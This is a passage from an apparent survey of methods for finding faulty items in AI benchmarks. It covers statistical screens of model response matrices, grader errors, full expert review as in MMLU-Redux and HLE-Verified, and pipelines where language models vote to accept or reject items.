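| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average correlation with the other questions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.26 | −0.71 |

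Q4 and Q5 look equally hard by score, with two models getting each right, but they differ in which models those were. The models that got Q4 right averaged 3 points on the other four questions, against 2 for those that missed it. For Q5 the averages are 0.5 and 3.25, so the weaker models did better on it than the stronger ones.

The covariance of two questions is the share of models that got both right, minus the share expected if the questions were unrelated. Two of the six models got both Q3 and Q4 right. Half of the models got Q3 right and a third got Q4 right, so the expected share is one sixth and the covariance is $\frac{1}{3}-\frac{1}{6}=\frac{1}{6}$. A third of the models also got Q5 right, but none got both Q4 and Q5 right, so the covariance of those two is $0-\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{3}=-\frac{1}{9}$. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two questions' standard deviations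 gives correlations of 0.71 and −0.5.

An expert checking Q5 might find that models A to D had all answered correctly and the key was wrong. Correcting the key would reverse the marks in Q5's column, making it look just like Q2's. Q5 also lowers the other questions' averages. Without it, Q4's average would be 0.51 instead of 0.26, so it is worth recalculating the averages after each round of repairs. With only six models, a column like Q5's could also arise by chance.

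Truong and colleagues use three statistics of this kind. The first is an item's average tetrachoric correlation, a correlation measure for right-or-wrong data, with the other items. The second compares the item's covariances with what chance would produce. The third is the item's correlation with the total score.

### What reviewers found at the top of the list

Truong and colleagues applied the tetrachoric version to nine benchmarks, using the answers of 40 to 91 models from HELM, a public leaderboard. Reviewers then read the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. They found real faults in 42 of the 50 (84%) in the benchmark where the method worked best, and in fewer in the others.

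The reviewers' expertise varied. Two licensed medical professionals read the three medical benchmarks, a native Thai speaker read the Thai exam questions, and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment read the two mathematics sets. One of AIR-Bench's original authors reviewed the flagged items in that safety benchmark. For a commonsense science benchmark and a mixture of five MMLU subjects, which included econometrics and abstract algebra, the team relied on public sources such as Wikipedia. Fifty items is a fifth of the smallest benchmark but less than 1% of AIR-Bench, so the precision figures cover very different shares of the benchmarks.

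Some of the faults would have been hard to find by reading. One AIR-Bench prompt tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype by asking for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (slang for a woman) who runs a technology company. Models that missed the slang wrote about birds and scored better, a reversal that can produce a negative correlation. Some MMLU questions came from sources with five options, and whoever cut them to four removed the correct one. The screen also led the GSM8K reviewer to 16 invalid questions that the platinum revision had missed.

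Because GSM8K has known faults, the method can be checked further down the list. All three statistics did better than the measure of variation that Vendrow and colleagues had used. They found many faults early on, but the rate then dropped sharply. Each statistic missed some faults that another caught. Flagging items that any of the three marked as anomalous eventually found more faults than flagging only those marked by all three, although the stricter rule did better at first.

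To save the experts more time, Truong and colleagues suggest having a language model review the suspicious items first. It receives the question, the key and several models' responses, and gives a verdict with a short reason for the expert to check. They tested OpenAI's o1 on the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 of which were invalid, nearly all because of grading problems. Comparing a response with the key is relatively easy for a language model, so this was a favourable test. The reported precision of 98% doesn't fit the counts. With about 30 invalid questions, precision would be 100% if there were no false positives and 97% or less if there were any. The figure may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly.

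### More models and a better curve

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran a larger version with 114 models and 20,986 items. The seven benchmarks include mathematics and science questions, but most of the items come from preference benchmarks, where the task is to pick the best of several responses. One item is about business etiquette in Japan, and the response marked as better includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

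They fit a curve to each item that shows how the chance of matching the key changes with ability:

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

In this formula, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is how steeply the curve rises. The floor $c$ is the chance that a very weak model matches the key by guessing, and the ceiling $d$ is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. A sound item, even a very hard one, should have a ceiling near 1. Land and Bikel therefore fit every item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compare how probable each version makes the observed answers. They flag the item if the version with a ceiling of 0 fits better, since in that version models become less likely to match the key as they improve.

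This rule flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they could fit. Of those, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious, leaving aside the subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. But 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items is about 550, so the rule caught only a little over half of the mislabelled or subjective items.

However, these figures measure agreement with another language model. GPT-5.4 judged which items were mislabelled after reading arguments by strong models for and against each key. It was also one of the 114 models, although leaving it out barely changed the ranking. A mistake shared by strong models could cause an item to be flagged and also lead GPT-5.4 to confirm the flag. Land and Bikel read the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real faults but sometimes judged a key correct when the item was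 a matter of taste.

They also tried a much simpler score, which ranks items by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key. Its precision over the whole list was 79%, compared with 81% for the curve. The curve had a clearer advantage near the top of the list, but only with many models. The next table gives the precision of each score among the 100 most suspicious items.

| Models used | Fitted curve | Ten strongest models |
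|---:|---:|---:|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

(In the last row, the simple score uses all seven.) So with around 15 models, a team could skip the statistics and just check the items where the strongest models disagree with the answer key.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) propose another measure in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*. For each pair of items, it finds the most variation in one item's results that could be explained by a rule under which a better result on the other item never predicts a worse result. It then attaches a minus sign if results on the two items tend to move in opposite directions. They score each measure by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen good one. Theirs reached 0.91, 0.87 and 0.86 on three benchmarks,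 while ordinary correlation reached 0.89, 0.87 and 0.87. The differences are small, and both measures take only seconds to compute. Truong and colleagues had found some of the bad items by following correlations, so the test may favour measures of this type.

None of these scores shows what is wrong with an item. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds that a single score also hides how an item behaves across the range of models. An item might separate weak models from average ones very well and fail only to separate the best models from each other. The paper proposes a more detailed profile for each item, based on repeated answers from a series of models.

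### Audits with lower yields

Two other audits confirmed only about a quarter of their flags.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer and it differed from the answer key. They flagged 1,140 questions and checked 998 of them with GPT-5.4, which they restricted to official vulnerability databases and similar sources. It found that the key was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and correct in 653. In another 16, neither the key nor the models' answer was right, and 91 remained uncertain. Two people checked a sample of 50 verdicts and confirmed 46.

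One confirmed fault was an arithmetic error in the answer key, which gave the total length of a network packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes instead of 52. Many other questions are less clear-cut. One involves rating the severity of a software flaw for which the official database lists two conflicting assessments. The key matched one assessment, and most models' answers matched the other. GPT-5.4 judged the models' answer correct because the description mentions only a loss of service.

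About 70% of the flags came from one benchmark, AthenaBench, which consists almost entirely of analytical tasks. Some of these tasks require a severity rating with eight parts, so models that get the same part wrong will give the same wrong answer. The voting rule may also have contributed, because it counted the votes of small specialist models and the strongest general models equally. In Land and Bikel's tests, counting every model equally was less precise than using only the top ten.

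Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, checked IslamicTurathBench, a set of 3,465 questions on classical Islamic scholarship. They flagged a question if two leading models both scored badly on it, if two model graders differed by at least half of the available mark, or if its answer didn't match the accompanying passage. After removing duplicates, they had 462 candidates. Experts corrected 112 of them (24%) and left the rest unchanged.

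Only 12 corrections changed which answer was marked correct in a multiple-choice question. The experts most often reworded a question (82 cases) or revised a reference answer (78), and many questions needed more than one correction. For open-ended questions, the experts also changed how many points an answer had to include.

Professors had already reviewed the whole set before this audit, so fewer faults probably remained. Both teams also checked all or most of the items over a threshold, while the 84% and 95% figures cover only the top of a ranked list. A precision of 24% may still be worthwhile. Gaben and colleagues' experts read 13% of the benchmark and found 112 questions to improve, or about one for every four they read.

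### When the grader causes the disagreement

A zero in the response matrix can mean that the model was wrong, that the answer key was wrong, or that the grader rejected a correct answer. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad problems. A mathematician first went through all the problems twice. The team edited 647 of them and set aside 247 that were unsuitable for automatic marking, for example because they asked for a proof.

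Two language models, GPT-5 mini and the benchmark's original grader, Omni-Judge, then graded the same answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. They disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. In 14, the benchmark was at fault. In the others, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. Most of the disagreements they examined therefore came from Omni-Judge's errors, which a reviewer who checked only the question and the answer key would have missed.

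The 14 faults had gone unnoticed in two careful readings. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The reference answer lists four pairs, the largest of which are (3, 1) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since $9\times2-1=17$ and $81+4=85=5\times17$. GPT-5 gave a more general answer that includes (9, 2). GPT-5 mini marked that answer wrong because it had been instructed to treat the reference as correct.

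The choice of grader also affected some models much more than others. Omni-Judge substantially lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 but barely changed GPT-5's. A biased grader could make sound items look suspicious, because a strong model might lose marks for how it writes its answers. It would make sense to check the grader on a sample before calculating correlations.

Programming benchmarks use tests to grade answers, and repeated failure by a single strong model can be enough to reveal faulty tests. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and selected the 138 that the model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution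 need not share, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description did not mention. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three, so models fixed the described bug and still failed.

All of these tasks had passed OpenAI's expert review in 2024. About 82 of the 138 audited tasks were faulty, and those alone make up 16% of the benchmark. The models' failures evidently pointed to faults that the first reviewers had missed or not thought serious.

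In OpenAI's later check of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged 249 of the 286 flagged tasks (87%) to be broken. The filter that flagged them read models' attempts, and a filter of this kind can also identify the line of a test that caused the failure, which a correlation alone can't do.

### Where the method stops working

The first difficulty is getting enough answers. Truong and colleagues found that precision rose with the number and variety of models, and recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large ones. They had only about 40 models for the Thai exam and AIR-Bench. Land and Bikel's full matrix holds roughly 2.4 million answers. Collecting that many may be affordable for multiple-choice questions, but less so when each answer takes a coding agent an hour. A new or private benchmark also has no leaderboard to take answers from, so its makers will probably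 have to rely on a few strong models, as Gaben and colleagues did.

Eighty models also give less information than eighty independent test-takers, because many of them were trained on the same data or on one another's outputs. Land and Bikel left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar, but they still think the effective number of independent models was below 114.

The derivation also breaks down if a benchmark tests several skills. Suppose some items need only legal knowledge, others need only programming, and the models that are better at one tend to be worse at the other. The two groups of items will then correlate negatively even if every key is right. Truong and colleagues extend their formula to this case. The sign of the covariance between two items depends on

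$$\lambda_j^{\top}\Sigma\,\lambda_k,$$

where $\lambda_j$ lists how much item $j$ draws on each skill and $\Sigma$ records how the skills vary together across models. If the skills rise together and no item rewards a lack of skill, the result can't be negative. If the correlation between legal and programming skill is −0.3, an item that needs only the first and one that needs only the second will have a negative covariance.

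This may matter less than it seems, because models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. In Berriche and colleagues' audit, a single dimension accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across 23 cybersecurity tasks. But that figure is for whole tasks and only ten models, so individual items could still behave differently. Land and Bikel found that reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, did relatively well on preference items and relatively badly on factual ones. For benchmarks that test several distinct skills, Hardy and colleagues recommend calculating the scores within each topic.

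In models' answers, a question with a tempting wrong option can look like one with a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On these items, weak models seemed to guess, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel assumed that GPQA's keys were right because they lacked the expertise to check them. The answers alone can't show whether the models or the key is wrong, so a subject expert has to decide.

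The opposite problem is that some faults produce no disagreement. If every model gives the same wrong answer and the key has it too, they are all marked correct, so the item's scores don't vary and its correlation with other items is undefined. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of the total, because every model except the reward models gave the same answer. They inspected by hand the 27 where the shared answer contradicted the key. On most of the rest, these models were all marked correct, and the method can't show whether they should have been.

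Tests that are too lenient are hard to spot for a similar reason. An incomplete solution passes, so no failure draws attention to the problem. OpenAI's engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro, but they started from a filter that used the tests as well as the results.

A benchmark's faults can also go unnoticed when models have seen the benchmark during training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A team that checked only the tasks GPT-5.2 failed would have missed this one.

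## Third view: experts should read every item

The third view is that experts should read every item, and that an item counts as sound only after one of them has judged it sound. When a screen passes an item, usually no expert looks at it. In OpenAI's check of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, 445 of the 731 tasks got no deeper review.

For HLE-Verified, Zhai and colleagues certified an item only if they had positive evidence that its question and answer were right. A screen instead keeps an item unless something looks wrong. This difference matters most for faults that nobody anticipated, such as the stereotyped questions that QIMMA's reviewers threw out. Without the reviewers, any of those questions that passed the screen would have stayed in.

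Some faults also take a specialist to notice. Gema and colleagues say missing context is especially hard to catch. For instance, MMLU's professional law questions assume American law without stating it. A lawyer from another country would probably notice at once, but a model that also assumes American law will answer without flagging the omission.

One item in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) concerned speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. The item asked what share of the proposals is accepted if the same model does both jobs. The answer key was "less than 1", on the grounds that two ways of running a model on a graphics chip give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1 because the question was about the algorithm, not the hardware. The original answer had some basis, and it takes someone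 who knows the field to see which answer the question calls for.

Another argument for having experts read every item is that it gives the answer key authority. A benchmark score is supposed to show how often a model gives answers that experts accept. If only a model has approved the answer key, no person can defend it when another model disagrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the organisers of HLE required a contributor's name and institution with every question to ensure accountability.

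### MMLU-Redux: 14 experts and 5,700 questions

To build MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 14 experts read all of them. Where possible, the experts also traced questions to their sources, such as textbook quizzes or exam papers.

They checked four things in a fixed order:

1. Is the question clear and complete?
2. Are the options clear?
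3. Does exactly one option answer the question?
4. If so, is it the option in the key?

The first check an item fails determines its error type. The third check has two error types, one for no correct option and one for several correct options. The order makes sense because nobody can judge the answer key of a question whose meaning is unclear.

The experts found errors in more than 9% of the questions they read. The estimate for all of MMLU is lower, at 6.49%, because the samples give every subject equal weight and the larger subjects had fewer errors. This estimate depends on experts having read a random sample, so a screen alone could not have produced it.

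Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions. The answer key was wrong in 33 of them, often on easy questions such as one that describes a pandemic and asks what it is called. Gema and colleagues suspect that most of these errors arose when someone converted the source material into a dataset. In formal logic, the key for one question listed $(F \land L) \land \neg C$ as correct and $F \land L \land \neg C$ as wrong, although the brackets make no difference.

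Leaving out the faulty questions changed how ten strong models ranked. Llama 3.1 405B came eighth on all 100 virology questions and tied for first on the 43 sound ones. But the best model answered only three more of those 43 correctly than the worst, so it is easy to read too much into the changes.

### The 2024 test of models as error detectors

Gema and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same errors. They had GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B label each question "ok" or "not ok". Some prompts included two examples of each type of error, some told the model to reason step by step, and some added five related paragraphs from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages.

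They reported recall and two scores that combine it with precision. Writing $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall, the general formula is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}.$$

F1 sets $\beta=1$ and weighs precision and recall equally. F2 sets $\beta=2$ and gives more weight to recall. This suits screening, because an expert can correct a false positive but will never see an item the screen misses. The table gives the best F2 score for each model, with all figures in percent.

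| Model | Prompt | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Opus | Wikipedia paragraphs | 82.6 | 28.7 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Wikipedia paragraphs | 57.0 | 27.5 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o | Examples and reasoning | 38.5 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Web passages | 28.5 | 22.4 | 24.7 |

Claude 3 Opus caught most of the errors, but its F1 and F2 scores imply that only about one in six or seven of its flags was right. At that precision, it must have flagged roughly half of the questions. These figures are rough because the published scores appear to be averages over subjects. A team that relied on the model would have read about half as many questions but missed a sixth of the errors. Without the added paragraphs, no model found even half of the errors.

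Gema and colleagues concluded that the models were not good enough to produce a high-quality dataset. That was a fair argument for human reading in 2024, but models have improved greatly since. According to Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierScience*, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in November 2023, compared with 70% for experts, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Answering questions is a different task from auditing them, but a model that can correctly define a pandemic has a good chance of noticing an answer key that gives the wrong definition. Repeating the test today would be difficult because MMLU-Redux is public and newer models may have trained on its labels.

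Not all newer screens do well against these labels. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) flags questions based on the probabilities that models assign to the answers. Nine of the 373 questions it shared with MMLU-Redux were faulty, and its signals each caught between two and four of them. Nine faults are too few to measure recall reliably, and the paper recommends the signals only for deciding which questions people should read first.

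### HLE-Verified: question, answer and solution judged separately

Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 items in HLE for HLE-Verified, released in February 2026. In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the final answer and the worked solution separately. Each of several models also attempted every item eight times, and a model compared their answers with the key. Repeated failures by strong models could prompt the experts to look at an item again, but agreement among the models did not count as proof that a key was right. Internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence and kept 641 items unchanged.

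In the second stage, two expert teams independently repaired the items that seemed fixable. Each team corrected the question, then the solution, then the answer, without changing what the item was meant to test. Models also proposed repairs. Internal experts then chose one version or combined several, and certified 1,170 revised items. The other 689 items remained uncertain.

Judging the parts of each item separately exposed wrong answers to sound questions. Among the mathematics items that did not pass the first stage, more than 92% of the questions were sound as written, but 36.8% of the answers were wrong. The pattern was almost the same in biology and medicine. An expert who checked only whether the questions made sense would have approved most of these items.

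Zhai and colleagues ran seven models on the text-only items before and after the repairs. The "edited items" in the table are those whose question or answer changed.

| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Edited items, before | Edited items, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
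| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the overall gain as 7 to 10 points, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. The order of the models did not change, except that one tie was broken. The repairs therefore matter more for judging how close models are to expert level than for judging which model is best.

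The gain over all items is about a quarter of the gain on edited items, which suggests that about a quarter of the text-only items had a faulty question or answer. Many of the 1,170 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score, so the share of faulty items is much smaller than the number of revisions might imply.

Higher scores are not proof that the repairs were right. Scores would also rise if the experts had accepted the models' proposals too readily.

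### Why "uncertain" should be a separate category

A reviewer who can choose only "sound" or "faulty" has to guess when in doubt. A wrong guess either keeps a faulty item that penalizes good answers or removes a valid question from the benchmark. Zhai and colleagues marked an item uncertain when the experts could not agree, or when settling it would take an unusual assumption, an authoritative outside source or knowledge that their reviewers lacked.

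The category also lets the error count show how much the reviewers could not determine. Between 47% and 74% of HLE's items needed some repair, counting repairs to the worked solutions, and the width of that range reflects the uncertain items. Users of the benchmark can report scores with and without those items to see whether a conclusion depends on them.

Much of the uncertainty reflects the reviewers' backgrounds. The experts had trained in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and repairs focused on those fields. In engineering and in the humanities and social sciences, they could confirm only about a quarter of the questions that reached the second stage, and they marked most of the rest uncertain. Deleting those items would have removed much of two subject areas without evidence that the items were bad. Physics doesn't fit this explanation, because it was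 one of the reviewers' fields and they still confirmed only 30% of its remaining questions.

### FrontierScience: complete reading during construction

Experts can read every item more easily while a benchmark is being written, because the question writers can still answer queries and replace bad questions. OpenAI's FrontierScience has one set of olympiad-style problems and one of research problems. At least one independent expert reviewed each olympiad problem and at least two reviewed each research problem, checking the question, the answer or marking scheme, and the explanation. If the writer and reviewer could not agree, the team discarded the question. Experts then reviewed all the remaining questions. The team published 160 of more than 700 questions and kept the rest private.

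Discarding disputed questions avoids the need for an uncertain category. But it probably favours questions on which experts readily agree, and those may not be typical of research.

The mathematicians who wrote the questions for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) could read one another's work, and their discussions led them to fix several errors, some major. In several cases, a contributor found a mistake just by writing out the full solution. The mathematicians could also see models' answers, so the corrections can't all be credited to human reading. The organisers also had a language model review every question after the workshop.

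### Reading an item and solving it

MMLU-Redux shows how quickly reading every item becomes impractical. Its 14 experts covered 5,700 questions and left 8,342 unread. If the 6.49% error estimate is right, between 350 and 400 of those unread questions are faulty.

Solving an item takes far longer than reading it. The research problems in FrontierScience should each take a scientist at least three to five hours, so two reviewers who each solved all 200 or more would need at least 1,200 hours between them. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, independent solvers attempted only 20 of the 67 items in the two lowest levels. Without seeing the stored answers, they reproduced 19 of them.

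HLE shows that errors can remain when experts read questions without solving them. Its organisers sent about 13,000 questions to reviewers with graduate degrees, and each question got one to three reviews before a second round of approval. Many questions were so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the whole solution, only to check that the question met the guidelines. Zhai and colleagues later found many items to repair, even though experts had read every one.

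HLE's selection process made this worse. Before expert review, a difficulty check rejected questions that models could answer. A question with a wrong key will almost always pass this check, because even a model that solves it correctly won't match the key. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. The check leaves 194 sound questions and nearly all 30 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to about 13%. Experts need to review the remaining questions much more carefully than ordinary exam questions.

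### When experts disagree or overlook a fault

Experts often disagree about the same item. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators in five subjects. On whether a question had an error, the agreement coefficient was a perfect 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. The 57% figure for virology therefore comes from a subject where the experts disagreed fairly often.

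HLE's organisers had students from leading American universities fully solve two samples of 200 questions. Organisers, authors and auditors discussed each reported error until they agreed, and the organisers put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18% when several reviewers considered each question, but would have been 25% if one objection had been enough. So more than a quarter of the questions that a single expert would have rejected were accepted after other reviewers considered them.

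The organisers, who were defending their own benchmark, give some plausible reasons. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others didn't. Some answers came from a contributor's own experiments and were hard to confirm in the literature. Some reviewers looked for the best possible answer when the question asked only for the best listed option. An expert's objection can be a false positive too, and a team that reads every item will have more objections to sort through.

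Expert readers also miss faults, even when several check the same item. Three engineers had read each SWE-bench task before OpenAI's audit found serious faults in dozens of them, and expert reviewers also missed some faults in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compares the findings of an automated audit with 21 issues that people had identified independently. The audit found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches, along with real defects that the human review had not covered.

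## Fourth view: models should settle most items and experts the remainder

The fourth view is that models should accept, reject or relabel most items on their own, and experts should see only the unclear ones. Most teams don't have enough expert time to read every item, and even checking only the flagged ones can take too much. In MisleadQA, two models flagged almost a quarter of the candidates. At that rate, experts would have to check more than 7,000 questions in a benchmark of 30,000.

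Ye and colleagues make this case for medicine. To set a single answer key, a physician may have to read a patient's notes and judge what they mean, so benchmarks that physicians label in full tend to be small. Ye and colleagues expect model-made keys to become more common as benchmarks get harder, and they want physicians to spend their limited time on the cases where a review is most likely to change the key.

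The approach only works if a team can tell which verdicts are doubtful, and the usual method is to collect repeated votes. If a model gives the same verdict every time and other companies' models agree, the item is probably clear. If the votes split, an expert should review it. The team can choose how close a vote must be to require review, depending on how many hours its experts have.

### EpiQAL: nine votes on every option

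Wei, Min and colleagues (2026), in *EPIQAL*, describe a benchmark of 1,432 multiple-choice questions about research articles on tropical diseases. One model wrote the questions and options from the articles. Three models from other companies (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and GLM-4.5-Air) then checked each option in four steps:

1. A checker reads the evidence and the option, which the question-writing model has labelled correct or incorrect. It votes to keep the option if the evidence supports that label and the reasoning makes sense.
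2. Each of the three checkers votes three times, with some randomness in its output, so every option gets nine votes.
3. A script rejects options with fewer than five votes to keep and accepts those with six or more. Options with exactly five go to a human reviewer.
4. If a question loses all its correct options, the team discards it.

One question was about which two amoeba species a study had used. A supposedly incorrect option named the right two species in reverse order, and all nine votes were to reject it.

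| | Recalling facts | Multi-step inference | Reconstructing conclusions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Options accepted automatically | 86.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% |
| Options rejected automatically | 9.8% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Options sent to a person | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Questions needing review | 11.0% | 6.2% | 11.6% |
| Questions discarded | 3.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

Fewer than 4% of options needed human review. The share of questions needing review was higher, at 6% to 12%, because each question has several options and a close vote on any of them sends the question to a person.

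The range for human review is narrow. If the checkers voted by tossing coins, only about 25% of options would get exactly five votes and go to review. Another 25% would get six or more and pass without it.

The rule also misses some disagreements between models. If each checker votes the same way all three times, the total can only be 0, 3, 6 or 9, so an option reaches a person only if at least one checker votes inconsistently. When two checkers always vote to keep an option and the third always votes to reject it, the option passes with six votes. Consistent rejection by one model seems at least as good a reason for review as inconsistent votes from one model, so it would make sense to review those options too.

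After finishing the benchmark, Wei and colleagues had three doctoral students with biomedical training rate 120 questions on a scale from 1 to 3. Answer correctness averaged at least 2.81 in each part of the benchmark. A coauthor who specializes in epidemiology rated 30 questions without seeing the students' scores and almost always agreed with them about which were acceptable. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the benchmark relies on automated checks. The ratings also can't show how many sound options the checkers rejected.

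### How much nine votes are worth

Votes from nine models provide much less information than nine independent opinions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the one most of 100 human annotators chose.

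If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

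The votes were still a useful measure of doubt. The majority was right on 72% of all pairs and 91% of those where all nine models agreed. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so models would probably make fewer errors on clearer material. But EpiQAL's nine votes come from only three models, so they may be even less informative than Kohli's nine.

### CaptionQA: two models answer the question

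Benchmark builders can also accept items automatically by comparing models' answers with the key, as in the second view. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build a set of 33,027 questions about 657 images. The benchmark tests whether a written caption contains the information someone would need from the picture.

Three OpenAI models wrote the questions. Scripts and other models removed near-duplicates and questions that a model could answer without the image. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered each remaining question with the image in view. Besides the normal options, they could choose one of four others:

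- the question is ambiguous;
- the image doesn't contain the answer;
- the question isn't suitable for testing captions;
- none of the options is correct.

A question entered the benchmark directly if both models chose the keyed answer. All other questions went to human annotators, who corrected, reworded or discarded them. Without the four extra choices, a model would have to pick a normal option and might choose the keyed answer even if the question was bad.

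Yang and colleagues report that this reduced the number of questions people had to review by more than 90%. They estimate that a new subject area with about 10,000 questions would cost $40 to $60 in model fees and take three to five hours to check. If the models sent 1,000 questions to the annotators, they would have only 11 to 18 seconds for each. The estimate therefore holds only if annotators decide very quickly or have far fewer questions to check.

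They also sampled 50 questions from each of the four subject areas before and after this stage. The share of sound questions in each area rose from 86–88% to 95–100%. At the final rates, about 850 of the benchmark's questions would still be faulty, though the samples are too small for a precise estimate.

Some of those faults result directly from the saving in labour. On average, about 13% of the questions were faulty before the check. If annotators read fewer than 10% of the questions, at least 3% must have been faulty and unread, even if every question they read was faulty. GPT-5 had also written some of the questions it checked. If it misread an image the same way both times, only Gemini could catch the mistake.

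The saving also depends on the models approving most items. For *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of questions about information-rich images, automatic screening accepted only 1,631 of 8,960 items. Two annotators divided the whole set between them, and the team accepted every item after revisions. If the annotators had skipped the items that passed screening, they would still have had to review 82% of the set.

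### MMPCBench: models delete first

In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) let models delete items but not accept them. The benchmark tests whether a model notices a flawed request, such as an anatomy question paired with a geometric diagram. An item is sound here if it is unanswerable for the intended reason.

They started with questions from existing benchmarks and used three models to introduce twelve kinds of flaw, which produced about 12,000 candidates. The two models that had not generated a candidate then checked whether it had the right kind of flaw and whether it was truly unanswerable. They deleted any candidate that failed even one check, which left 4,832. Two graduate students reviewed each of these, with a third settling disagreements, and kept 3,146.

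The models therefore deleted about 60% of the candidates before anyone had looked at them. The students then rejected 1,686 (35%) of the candidates that both models had passed. If the models had also been allowed to accept items, more than a third of the benchmark would have been items that the students rejected. The same kind of check may work well for questions about what an image shows but much less well for judging whether a question is unanswerable.

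Li and colleagues do not describe any human check of the roughly 7,200 deleted candidates. Some may have been sound, and if the models deleted flaws too subtle for them to notice, the benchmark became easier for models.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

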